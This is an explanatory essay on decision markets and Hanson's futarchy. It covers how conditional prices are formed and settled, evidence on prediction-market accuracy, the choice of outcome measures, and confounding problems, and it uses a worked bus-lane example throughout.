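# Decision markets and futarchy as checks on policy choices

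## What a decision market is and what futarchy proposes

A decision market is a set of bets on the results of each option open to a decision maker. For example, traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and, separately, on what will happen if it does not. The government can compare the two prices before it chooses. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea in 1996. He later proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters and their representatives decide a country's goals and decision markets are used to choose policies. Both ideas are based on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now run prediction markets on elections, sport and economic statistics, with billions of dollars traded each month.

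### How two prices become a verdict

A contract might pay $1 if the average commute in a certain city is under 40 minutes in 2028, and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to profit by buying at any price below 60 cents or selling at any price above it. People who disagree trade, and the price they settle on can be read as a probability. The exchange can sell a pair of contracts for $1, one that pays if the commute is under 40 minutes and one that pays if it is not, because it will owe exactly $1 either way. The two prices therefore have to add up to $1, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, which supports this reading. The reading is still approximate, since a dollar may be worth more to traders in one outcome than in the other. For example, a delivery firm that congestion would hurt might overpay for the contract that pays if commutes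 are longer, as insurance.

Now suppose the city is deciding on a bus-lane scheme. The exchange opens two markets in the commute contract and gives each a refund clause. Trades in one stand only if the council adopts the scheme, and trades in the other stand only if the council rejects it. Say the if-adopted price settles at $0.62 and the if-rejected price at $0.55. A trader who buys one contract in each market faces these results:

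| What happens | If-adopted contract, bought at $0.62 | If-rejected contract, bought at $0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme adopted, commute under 40 minutes | gains $0.38 | gets the stake back |
| Scheme adopted, commute 40 minutes or more | loses $0.62 | gets the stake back |
| Scheme rejected, commute under 40 minutes | gets the stake back | gains $0.45 |
| Scheme rejected, commute 40 minutes or more | gets the stake back | loses $0.55 |

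The refund makes the bet conditional. Suppose *a* is the chance that the council adopts the scheme, *q* is the trader's estimate of the chance of a short commute if it does, and *p* is the price. The expected profit from buying is *a* × (*q* − *p*), because the trader gets the price back if the council says no. As long as *a* is above zero, the buyer gains on average exactly when *q* is above *p*, so the buyer only has to consider the futures in which the bus lanes exist. But the size of the profit depends on *a*. If the scheme has a 2% chance of adoption, correcting a ten-cent error in the price earns a fifth of a cent per contract on average.

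*Policy Markets*, the 1996 web page where Hanson first described the idea, also describes a version that needs no refunds. The exchange splits $1 into four tickets, one for each row of the table, and only the ticket for what happens pays. Traders swap the ticket "adopted and under 40 minutes" for a package of both "adopted" tickets. If the package costs 50 cents and the single ticket 31 cents, the ratio is 0.62, which is by definition the conditional probability of "under 40 minutes" given adoption.

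The price gap is the if-adopted price minus the if-rejected price, which is 7 points here. Traders think the city is 7 percentage points more likely to meet its 40-minute target with the bus lanes than without them. The gap doesn't show how many minutes anyone would save. To estimate an amount, the exchange can issue a contract that pays in proportion to the outcome measure, the published quantity used to settle the bets. The contract's price then estimates an average instead of a probability.

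### From a web page to a form of government

On the April 1996 page, Hanson asked whether war was more likely if the United States re-elected Bill Clinton. He proposed to answer with two sets of bets on war, one called off if Clinton lost and the other called off if he won. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson described the invention as a combination of two old ideas. One was that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information. The other, which he learned as a routine calculation in decision theory at Caltech, was that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. Until then, like most people who take up the subject, he had been thinking about markets on the topics that pundits discuss. Over the years, when such people came to him and he pitched decision markets instead, they usually lost interest.

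*Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999), a talk given in October 1999, presented decision markets as a way to reinvent the policy-advice industry, with the expected level of crime under gun control as a sample question. A journal article with the same title appeared that year. A short manifesto on "futarchy" followed in August 2000, and a month later Hanson circulated the first version of the long paper that is still the main statement of the proposal. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) is a revision of that paper, which the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published in 2013 (Hanson, 2013). Between the first version and these later ones, Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which was meant to estimate trends in the Middle East under different American policies. Its sponsors cancelled it in July 2003, after critics labelled it "terrorism futures".

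The basic rule in *Futarchy* (Hanson, 2000) is that a proposed policy becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. Elected representatives define "national welfare" as a formula and oversee the agencies that measure it afterwards. A very simple formula would average the square root of GDP over future years, with each year weighted a few per cent less than the one before. A fuller one, which Hanson calls GDP+, could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. Each proposal would have two markets, one estimating welfare if the proposal is adopted and the other estimating welfare if the status quo continues.

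The longer paper adds safeguards to this rule. Representatives may discover too late that their formula has a flaw, so a second market can veto a proposal if traders expect it to lower welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. Courts can strike down a policy that violates constitutional rights or that changes how the agencies measure welfare. Hanson suggests, as an illustration, that "clearly" could mean a price difference of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Anyone could submit a proposal for a $100,000 fee and would receive $1 million if it passed.

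Hanson wrote the paper as an engineer would, to show that futarchy deserved a prototype, and he did not claim that it would work. He wanted laboratory experiments and trials inside companies long before any constitutional change.

### The three assumptions

Hanson says futarchy appeals to people who accept three claims: that democracies fail largely because they do not pool enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institutions known for pooling it, and that people can tell afterwards which nations are rich and happy and which are poor and miserable.

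Hanson supports the first claim with evidence about voters and national economies. In a survey he cites, only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. On tariffs and immigration, policy often follows public opinion over expert advice, and governments that do consult academics often want to justify a decision they have already made. Growth rates also differ enormously between countries, including democracies, and Hanson finds it hard to imagine nations adopting harmful policies so often if everyone knew they were harmful. This last step is the weakest, because a tariff can survive when the industry it protects is well organised, even if every economist and most voters know its cost. Hanson grants that failures of coordination and commitment matter too, but replies that futarchy would still be worth having if it made them no worse.

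The second assumption is supported by an argument about incentives and a list of results. People who spot an error in a market price can profit by trading on it, while those who bet badly lose money and, with it, influence. In laboratory experiments, as few as four traders, with $4 and four minutes, pooled their information well. Outside the laboratory, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, election markets came closer to the result than national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official printer sales forecasts in six of eight cases. Eight sales forecasts are very few, and Hanson acknowledges that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, which is the comparison most relevant to a government choosing between a market and an expert panel.

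Hanson's third assumption is modest as he words it. Nobody doubts that people in Sweden are on average better off than people in Ethiopia, even though no official could tell a particular Ethiopian what to eat for lunch. Economists already recommend policies because statistics link them to higher GDP. Hanson argues that anyone who accepts such advice should also accept it from traders, who can read the same statistics and probably have good reasons if they disagree. But the gap between Sweden and Ethiopia is very large, and a single policy may change national welfare too little to detect amid the noise in market prices. Hanson therefore suggests bundling decisions. A market could judge a general rule for all stadium projects, and that rule could leave each stadium to a smaller market in regional welfare. A further difficulty is whether any formula can capture what voters care about, which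 is a problem even for something as small as the choice of a 40-minute line.

### What kind of check it is

A decision market estimates how well a policy will work before anyone knows the result, whereas an audit or evaluation study comes after the money is spent. That timing is the main attraction, but it has a drawback, because only the option that the decision maker picks is ever tested. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange at the University of Iowa, offered an early example. In 1996 its prices could be combined to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Clinton, and there was always someone whom traders expected to do better than Bob Dole. Because the party nominated Dole, who lost, nobody can find out whether the traders were right about the others.

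The verdict also comes without a stated reason. A reader of a cost-benefit report can look up the assumed traffic volumes and dispute them, but a price gap of 7 points comes with no stated assumptions, and the traders behind it may have quite different reasons for thinking the bus lanes would help. Hanson treats this partly as a convenience, because voters who enjoy their political illusions need never hear the reasoning that contradicts them. It is a drawback for a council that has to defend its decision in public, though the council can reply that anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it and expect to profit. In *Policy Markets*, Hanson named this challenge, "Put up or shut up", as one of the main advantages over pundits, who face no penalty for being wrong.

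A decision market can be advisory, leaving the decision maker free to ignore its prices, or binding, with the prices determining the decision under a rule fixed in advance. One of Hanson's scenarios describes a binding market at a company whose charter obliges the board to dismiss the chief executive if the share price conditional on dismissal is clearly higher than the price conditional on keeping him. "Clearly" could mean that, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the dismissal market offer more than sellers in the other market ask.

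An advisory market leaves room for judgement about whatever the outcome measure misses, and a city could start one without giving up any authority. It also leaves officials free to cite the prices when they agree with them and ignore them otherwise. Advisory prices can also be harder to interpret than binding ones. If directors know things that traders do not, their decision to keep a chief executive is good news about him, and traders will allow for that in the "keep" price. Hanson thinks either letting the informed insiders trade or letting the prices determine the decision would solve this problem. However, a binding market gives people with an interest in the result a stronger motive to manipulate the price.

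### How well ordinary prediction markets forecast

Most of the evidence that traders can forecast comes from markets without a refund clause, and the amount of this evidence has grown greatly since 2024. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

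Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used trading records that Kalshi supplied for the month before the November 2024 American election. In the national race, the four market-based forecasters without tight limits on stakes scored better (0.166 to 0.185) than the three poll-based models (0.241 to 0.252). Kalshi also beat the models in the seven battleground states and across nineteen Senate races. The national scores are less decisive than they look because they reflect a single election, in which the markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning at roughly 57 to 59%, the models put it near 50%, and he won. State results in the same year tend to move together, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

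The records of who sets the price are more useful for judging decision markets. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, which critics had taken as proof of bias. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the way they bet was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. Hanson had relied on a similar, older finding from Iowa, where traders who posted offers for others to accept made a sixth as many errors as the rest. A price can be accurate even when most traders are poor forecasters, provided enough of the money belongs to people who trade for profit.

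The result reversed in markets with little money. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, compared with more than $250 million on the presidential winner. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these districts, barely better than chance, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored a better 0.192. A market on bus lanes would probably be closer in size to one on a House district than to one on the presidency.

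Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* is less favorable. It examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the same campaign. As one of their Vanderbilt colleagues reported in Good Authority, 93% of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Kalshi's spokesman objected, in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the proper test is calibration, meaning whether events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time. His objection to the ranking is reasonable, since exchanges that list harder questions will get more of them wrong. But it doesn't address Clinton and Huang's other finding that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges. When two prices for the same event differ, at least one is wrong, and an error of a few points could change the result of a decision market if the policies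 it compares are only a few points apart.

Calibration also varies. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that political prices are persistently too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70% happens more than 70% of the time. Short-horizon weather markets err in the opposite direction. Three economists, one at the Federal Reserve, found Kalshi's forecasts of interest-rate decisions "roughly consistent" with expert surveys, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026). They also found that its errors on inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of the Bloomberg consensus, according to Fortune (2026). In a test described in an Advisor Perspectives column (2026), teams of "superforecasters", amateurs with an unusually good record under the psychologist Philip Tetlock's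 methods, had better Brier scores than Polymarket's prices.

The most sceptical review, published in Asterisk (2026), is by the builder of Google's current internal prediction market. He sorted about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found 6,797 that could be useful to people other than gamblers. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but he found no significant relation in shorter ones. Early Kalshi markets on COVID-19 case numbers averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them put the chance that German cases would pass a threshold at 3%, and cases went on to pass it. He also reports that Metaculus, a forecasting site where he was chief technology officer, tried conditional questions of the form "if policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?", but the institutions meant to use the answers did not use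 them.

None of this record transfers to decision markets without further argument. Researchers can check the accuracy of an ordinary market because every contract settles. In a decision market, they can check either the if-adopted price or the if-rejected price, depending on the council's decision, but never the gap between them, which is what the council wanted to know. Errors that would be tolerable in an election forecast also matter more here. If each price in the bus-lane case could be 4 points out, the true gap might lie anywhere from −1 to 15. Traders are also less willing to put money into a bet that may end in a refund two years later. Even two perfectly calibrated prices may differ because of the circumstances in which councils adopt bus lanes. Hanson calls this error decision selection bias in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* and considers it avoidable.

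## Choosing the outcome measure and writing the contracts

Before trading starts, the organisers of a decision market have to choose the number on which the bets will settle and write contracts that tie payments to it. Good traders can't make up for a poor choice, because they earn money by forecasting the published number, whether or not it is the right one.

### What to measure

A good outcome measure has to meet several conflicting requirements. It should cover what people care about, be available soon, and be reported by someone with no stake in the result. The policy's effect on it must also be large enough to distinguish from its ordinary fluctuations.

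A national welfare index is the broadest outcome measure. Hanson would start from GDP and let representatives amend the formula by citing real or hypothetical choices where a new version seems to lead to better decisions. The index could include things that have no market price. Hanson suggests that independent commissions could rank city centres around the world for beauty and comfort, with the median ranking counting towards a city's welfare. Several agencies could calculate the index separately, with the median of their results as the official figure. He expects some of the hardest decisions to concern births and migration, since a formula has to specify whose welfare counts. But figures for the index become available late, and most policies barely change them.

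For firms, Hanson's *Reply to Moldbug* recommends profits or the share price. A share price is available every trading day, and no official calculates it. Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism* predicts early adoption by companies with public shares and by crypto projects with a public token, a tradable digital unit that can serve as a share. Their measures are simple, hard to sabotage and widely agreed on, and heavy trading in the share makes small differences easier to detect. However, a share price reflects only the value that reaches the owners, so a firm that saves money by polluting a river may score well.

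Small changes in how a financial measure is defined can also matter a lot. Hanson's *Futarchy Details* describes an organisation that has $100 invested in it and uses the capital it attracts over twenty years as its outcome measure. Someone offers to invest $1 more in exchange for 60% of the ownership. If nothing else changes, the offer raises the measure, so traders should approve it, even though the existing owners would lose more than half the value of their stake. A measure based on the price of each existing share would fall, so traders should reject the offer. Hanson is not confident that even the best measure would prevent every such transfer, and he suggests letting early decisions prohibit certain kinds of later proposal.

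A single policy indicator, such as the average commute, can be measured within a year or two and responds visibly to the policy. But it is narrow, leaving out residents without jobs, shopkeepers waiting for deliveries and the cost of a bus ticket. The 40-minute threshold adds another distortion, because a small change in the average can produce a noticeable price gap. If traders' uncertainty about the 2028 average follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes, the 7-point gap in the bus-lane case corresponds to a saving of about 22 seconds per journey, which a council might not think worth the cost of painting the lane.

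Hanson's *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* recommends one standard measure for nearly all big choices, with specialised measures only for decisions too small to affect it. His example for a central bank falls between the two. For each of the next forty quarters, it takes the growth rate and subtracts unemployment, inflation and a penalty for changes from one quarter to the next, then adds up the results. Economists mostly agree that these outcomes are relevant but disagree about the weights, so counting a point of inflation as exactly as bad as a point of unemployment is itself a contested choice.

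### Why a small policy disappears in GDP

A policy that raised American GDP by 0.05% would add about $15 billion a year to an economy of roughly $30 trillion, but that effect is much smaller than the uncertainty about GDP itself. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the American Congress, gave a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5% and 3.9% (CBO 2026). Each end of that range is 1.7 percentage points from the middle, which is 34 times the effect of the policy.

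Forecasts made late in the year can miss too. In September 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected growth of 1.4% for that year (Fortune, 2025), half a point below its previous forecast, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. The economy grew by 2.0%, according to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), even though a government shutdown held back the final quarter. Official forecasters also disagree. For 2026, the Federal Reserve forecast growth of 1.8%, the Congressional Budget Office 2.2% and the White House budget office 3.2%, according to a comparison by the American Action Forum.

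Suppose an exchange issues a contract that pays nothing if growth is −3% or lower and $1 if it is 7% or higher, with ten cents for each percentage point in between. The policy should then create a price gap of half a cent. Under Hanson's suggested test, the gap must be at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers. With a one-cent spread, the gap must reach two cents, so only policies that add at least 0.2% to GDP, or $60 billion a year, can pass.

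A recession or an oil shock would hit both branches, so its effect largely cancels when the two prices are compared. The trader still bears the risk, because one of the two bets is refunded and the other is exposed to everything that happens to the economy. Someone who correctly thinks the if-adopted contract is underpriced by half a cent expects to earn half a cent, with a standard deviation of about 17 cents. They would need about 4,600 independent bets like this before their average profit was two standard errors above zero. Markets are supposed to improve as poor forecasters lose money and influence, but at that rate the process would take longer than a trader's career.

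Hanson's remedy is to bundle small decisions and leave the details to narrower markets, which makes the effects visible. A defence rule, for example, could depend on the chance of deterring or winning a war. But most everyday decisions would then depend on narrow indicators, so choosing those indicators would matter as much as choosing the national formula.

### Whether voters can state values without stating beliefs

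Futarchy asks voters to choose values and traders to judge facts, which assumes that the two can be separated. Hanson had polled people on long-term goals such as stopping global warming, and a reader commenting on *Futarchy Futurism* objected that people want to stop it only because of the harm they expect it to do. How much harm it would do is a factual question, so by Hanson's own logic traders should judge it. The 40-minute target has the same problem. A council might choose it because it believes that shorter journeys make residents healthier and happier, and if that belief is wrong, the market will help the council pursue the wrong goal. The council could measure health and happiness directly, but those figures would arrive later and bus lanes would hardly affect them.

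Legislators could also use the welfare formula to choose policies. If they wanted a particular road, they could add a large bonus that applies only if someone builds it, and traders would then have to agree that the road raises welfare. Hanson would let courts forbid such terms, and he argues that the worst result would be something like ordinary democracy. But his design also allows the formula to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a judge would have to decide whether a clause about preserving a forest, for example, expressed a value or was meant to impose a policy.

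The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed avoiding the formula. In his "predictocracy", traders forecast how later evaluators will judge a policy. Hanson replied that case-by-case judgements also contain errors about value. He compared them to data points, to which a statistician fits a simpler curve when there is more noise. The analogy works well if the errors are random, but badly if the formula leaves something out, such as unpaid care for relatives, because the formula is then wrong in the same direction every time.

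Sunil Suri's essay asked whether people could agree on one value. Hanson replied in *Response to Suri* that, under standard decision theory, consistent choices require a single scale, so any consistent form of government needs one. That is true of a single person, but a majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hanson concedes in his longer paper that better-informed voters might cycle in this way more often, and he suggests large legislatures with staggered terms to slow the cycling. These would make the formula more stable, but it would still be a political compromise that a different majority could have written differently.

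### When the measure becomes a target

Suri also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic stops being a good guide once people try to influence it. Hanson replied that democracies already have such a statistic, the number of votes, and that politicians game it. Every system needs some measure of who or what wins. It is fair to point out that present arrangements have the problem too, but voters who notice a trick can punish it for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. A trick that exploits a formula keeps working until legislators change the formula. Hanson's second market, which has veto power, helps only if traders expect that change within a year.

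An outcome measure can be gamed even when its figures are accurate. A city could reduce its average commute by making long journeys so unpleasant that the people who live furthest out give up their jobs. The survey would correctly show a shorter average commute, and traders would be right to forecast it. Hanson accepts that traders will favour policies that raise the measured outcome, whether they do so by raising welfare or by raising the error in the measure. He recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones. He argues that companies have similar trouble whenever they pay managers by results, and that they mostly cope.

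Hanson also considers a teacher who is paid for test scores and neglects everything the test leaves out. Economists often advise paying such a teacher a flat salary. Hanson thinks this advice doesn't apply to decision markets, because traders put no hidden effort into the outcome and care little about risk, so a welfare index can safely include important things that are hard to measure. He is right about traders, but the people who draft policies are in the teacher's position. In his own illustration, a successful proposal earns its author $1 million, which is a strong incentive to look for whatever the index overvalues.

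### Outcomes decades away

Many policies show their main effects long after a council would want its answer. Paul Hewitt, a critic of futarchy, argued that nobody could forecast national welfare twenty years ahead well enough to judge one policy, especially with many other policies in between. He added that one analysis of long-term markets had examined their prices only thirty days before settlement. Hanson, in *Hewitt on Futarchy*, answered that accuracy declines with distance but never reaches zero, and that a market only has to do better than existing institutions, whose members have little reason to look that far ahead. He acknowledged that all the direct comparisons so far covered fairly short periods. His argument is a good reason to run trials, but it gives a council no evidence that a market would forecast twenty years ahead better than its own planning department.

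Hanson (2000) responded to the same worry in *Re: Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs* by pointing out that "stock markets implicitly forecast out to infinity", since a share is worth the profits expected over all future years. But shareholders only need to estimate how one company will do. Annual GDP figures would also move the price of a twenty-year welfare contract, but they wouldn't show how much any single policy had contributed.

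If the formula covers the indefinite future, agencies must keep publishing figures for every definition that legislators have ever adopted. Hanson's simplest remedy is to define total welfare as this year's figure combined with next year's total, as officials define it then. Contracts could then settle soon, although much of their price would depend on what later legislators choose to count. To compensate traders for tying up their money, he would pay them in something that earns a return, such as shares in a broad stock fund. If welfare came out at 0.127, each contract would be worth 0.127 of a fund share. No contract can pay out after a catastrophe that destroys the exchange, so policies that prevent such a catastrophe would get no credit unless officials also estimated afterwards how close the country had come to one.

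A city can avoid most of this by using an early indicator, such as the commute in 2028, instead of the distant outcome. It then has to assume that the early and late effects are in the same direction. Bus lanes, for example, might slow traffic for two years and then help for the next twenty, once residents have changed their habits.

### Following a deposit through the market

Once the council has its measure, the exchange can write the contracts. Suppose a buyer wants 100 if-adopted contracts at $0.62 and deposits $62. The exchange replaces the deposit with 62 if-adopted dollars and 62 if-rejected dollars. An if-adopted dollar becomes an ordinary dollar if the council adopts the scheme and is worth nothing if it doesn't, and an if-rejected dollar does the opposite. The exchange runs no risk, because only one dollar of each pair will become an ordinary dollar.

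A seller who thinks $0.62 is too high deposits $100 and receives 100 if-adopted dollars and 100 if-rejected dollars. She then splits her if-adopted dollars into 100 contracts that pay if the average commute is under 40 minutes and 100 that pay if it is 40 minutes or more. Both sets are worthless if the policy is rejected. The buyer gives her his 62 if-adopted dollars for her 100 short-commute contracts. Both traders still have all their if-rejected dollars, which they can bet in the other branch in the meantime.

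When the council votes, the exchange cancels one branch. If the council rejects the scheme, all if-adopted dollars and the contracts made from them become void, and the if-rejected dollars turn into cash. If the council adopts it, the if-rejected dollars become void and the if-adopted contracts stay open until the 2028 figure is available.

| Ending | Buyer, who deposited $62 | Seller, who deposited $100 | Total the exchange pays |
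|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme rejected | $62 | $100 | $162 |
| Scheme adopted, commute under 40 minutes | $100 | $62 | $162 |
| Scheme adopted, commute 40 minutes or more | $0 | $162 | $162 |

The total is always what the two of them deposited, so the exchange never has to ask anyone for money back. Bolton Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, explains a problem that could arise if an exchange let people trade in ordinary cash and then reversed the trades. Someone buys 100 contracts at 50 cents, sells them at 75 cents and withdraws the €25 profit. The decision then goes the other way, and the exchange has to recover money the trader has already spent.

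The split dollars prevent this. If the bus-lane buyer sells his 100 contracts at $0.75 before the vote, he receives 75 if-adopted dollars. He can recombine 62 of them with his 62 if-rejected dollars and withdraw $62 in cash. His profit is the remaining 13 if-adopted dollars, which are worth something only if the council votes yes.

### One market in four contracts

Bailey prefers a single market without refunds, which works like Hanson's four tickets from 1996. The two "adopted" contracts again cost 50 cents together, with the one for a commute under 40 minutes at 31 cents and the one for a longer commute at 19 cents, so the if-adopted price is still 31/50, or 0.62. If the matching "rejected" contracts cost 27.5 and 22.5 cents, the if-rejected price is 27.5/50, or 0.55.

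The buyer can still make the same bet. He spends $31 on 62 of each "rejected" contract, which guarantees him $62 if the council says no, and the other $31 on 100 contracts for "adopted, under 40 minutes". He again ends up with $62, $100 or nothing. Software could make these purchases for him and show him only an ordinary conditional bet.

With these contracts, people can also trade on the decision itself. The buyer who had 13 if-adopted dollars left over could sell the equivalent contracts for 50 cents a pair and receive $6.50 immediately. A shopkeeper who fears that the lanes will be built and fail could buy "adopted, 40 or more" as insurance, without betting on anything else.

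A visible chance of adoption also helps a trader who has an opinion only about the gap. Neither design guarantees this trader a profit, because they can know that the scheme helps without knowing whether commutes will be short or long. But if *a* is the chance of adoption, they can buy 1/*a* conditional contracts on a short commute in the adopted branch and 1/(1 − *a*) on a long commute in the rejected branch. Their expected profit is then the true gap minus the price gap, whatever the level of either price. If the true gap were 10 points and the price gap 7, their expected profit would be 3 cents. They need a reliable figure for *a*, which the four-contract market can supply if enough people trade in it.

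However, the division magnifies small price errors when an option is unlikely. With adoption at 50%, an error of a fifth of a cent in the 31-cent contract moves the if-adopted price by about 0.15 points. With adoption at 2%, the same contract costs 1.24 cents, and the same error moves the if-adopted price by about 3.5 points, half the gap the council is trying to measure. Bailey suggests that a separate automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, could trade the conditional contracts directly and keep their prices in line with the other four.

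### What the settlement clause must specify

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the Federal Reserve's median projection for real GDP change* (2025) shows how much detail even a simple forecasting question needs. It defines growth as the change from one fourth quarter to the next, names the table that holds the figure, gives a closing date and identifies the publication that will determine the answer. A decision market needs these details as well as a definition of the decision.

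The contracts need to define adoption, because the council might approve only half the bus lanes, or approve all of them and build none. They could define it as a recorded vote, by 30 June 2027, for a plan with at least 20 kilometres of lanes, and treat anything else, including no vote, as rejection. Traders would then price the outcome they expect after such a vote, allowing for the chance that the lanes are never built. Requiring finished lanes would bring the price closer to what residents want to know, but refunds would take longer. Hanson would let each proposal name its own interpreter. He notes that traders have to average over the possible meanings of vague wording, so a good policy may get a poor price if it is badly drafted.

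The clause needs a second date, for the outcome, and an exact source. "Average commute" could be a mean or a median, for residents or for everyone who works in the city, from door to door or only in the vehicle. The contracts should specify the survey, the table and the rounding, because a result of 39.96 minutes is under 40 but becomes 40.0 when rounded to one decimal place. They should also specify a substitute in case the city cancels the survey, or how the exchange will return the money.

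Statistical offices revise their figures. In September 2025 the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put American growth in 2024 at 2.5%, and by April 2026 the White House put it at 2.4%, a change twice the effect of the 0.05% policy. Contracts can settle on the first published figure, which pays traders sooner, or on a later one, which is usually more accurate. Either works if traders know which figure applies before they buy.

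Cases will still arise that the wording doesn't cover, so the contract should name an arbitrator who holds no contracts, list the documents the arbitrator may consult, and set a deadline for objections. After that deadline, the exchange pays and the result is final.

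## Checking whether the prices show the policy's effect

Suppose the city's contracts are sound and both prices are exactly right. The if-adopted price is then the probability of a short commute given that the council adopts the bus lanes, written P(outcome | adopted), where the bar means "given". The council needs P(outcome | do(adopt)), which is the probability of a short commute if it put in the lanes whatever the circumstances. The two can differ because a yes vote may be a sign of other things that affect commuting.

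### Three sources of error

A common cause is something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the bus lanes would have no effect on commuting times, but there is a 50% chance that the national government will give the city a grant for a new rail line. The average commute has a 76% chance of being under 40 minutes with the grant and a 41% chance without it. The grant would also free money in the city's budget, so the council is 60% likely to adopt the bus lanes if the grant arrives and 40% likely if it doesn't.

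| Combination | Chance of the combination | Chance of a short commute | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted, with grant | 30% | 76% | 22.8% |
| Adopted, no grant | 20% | 41% | 8.2% |
| Rejected, with grant | 20% | 76% | 15.2% |
| Rejected, no grant | 30% | 41% | 12.3% |

The council adopts the scheme in 50% of cases, and adoption is followed by a short commute in 31% of all cases, so the if-adopted price is 31/50, or $0.62. The if-rejected price is 27.5/50, or $0.55. These are the prices in the bus-lane case, and here the whole 7-point gap comes from the grant. A trader who knows that the lanes are useless can't profit by selling the if-adopted contract at $0.62. She would break even on average, because short commutes follow 62% of yes votes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an online essay from 2015, made this point about futarchy in general, using the examples of an election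 and a nuclear strike.

Reverse causation occurs when the outcome influences the decision. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), gives the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. If emissions rise, the climate becomes frightening and voters demand the treaty. Even a useless treaty is then a sign that emissions have gone up, so bets conditional on the treaty will show higher emissions than bets conditional on its absence. The bus-lane contracts avoid this because the council has to vote by June 2027 and the survey measures commutes in 2028. But the dates don't rule out a common cause, since bad traffic early in 2027 could push the council to act and still be there a year later.

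The decision maker may also know things that traders don't. In 2022, users of a market that ran on points instead of money put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They put the chance of a declaration at 5% and the overall chance of a launch at 6%, which implies a 5.4% chance of a launch without a declaration, since (6 − 0.05 × 18) / 0.95 ≈ 5.4. Much of the difference between 18% and 5.4% probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes clashing. But as Dynomight points out, nobody outside knew how aggressive NATO's leaders were. A declaration would suggest that they were very aggressive and might send tanks as well, so a launch could be more likely after a declaration even if the no-fly zone itself did no harm.

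Hidden information is technically another common cause, since what the leaders know or intend affects both their decision and the outcome. It deserves separate treatment because the decision maker can reduce it, for example by publishing a confidential traffic survey before the vote.

### The Maine Senate race

Sudden news can allow a rough estimate of an effect without conditional contracts. In July 2026 a new scandal hit Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine. In a day, traders raised the chance that he would drop out from 9% to 96%, and the chance that the Democrats would win the seat from 54% to 63%. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, divides the 9-point rise in the Democrats' chance by 0.87, the rise in the chance that he would drop out, and concludes that his candidacy was lowering their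 chance of winning by about 10 points.

The division works because the party's overall chance is an average of its chances with and without him. If *w* is its chance with him and *e* is the gain from his leaving, the prices before the news give *w* + 0.09*e* = 0.54, and those after it give *w* + 0.96*e* = 0.63. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.87*e* = 0.09, so *e* is 10.3 points. The party's chance was about 53% with him and 63% with an unknown replacement.

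This assumes that *w* and *e* stayed the same all day, and the post acknowledges that the news must have mainly changed the chance of his leaving. If the scandal also took 3 points from the Democrats whoever ran, the gain from his leaving was 12/0.87, or nearly 14 points. If unrelated good news added 3 points that day, the gain was only about 7. We can therefore be fairly confident that his leaving would help the Democrats, but not about how much.

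The post is only partly right that a decision market would have continuously shown how much keeping Platner hurt Democrats, even before any scandal. Before the news broke, the scenarios in which he withdrew were probably ones in which something had gone badly wrong for him, perhaps damaging the party too, while those in which he stayed were mostly free of new scandals. The price gap would have compared a party recovering from a crisis with a party that never had one, so it could have understated what Democrats would gain by replacing him when nothing had gone wrong.

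### The chief executive in the oval

Hanson first discussed decision selection bias in a talk in October 1999. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, he warned that if traders expect the decision maker to use information that the traders lack, the prices may favor a choice the traders believe is wrong.

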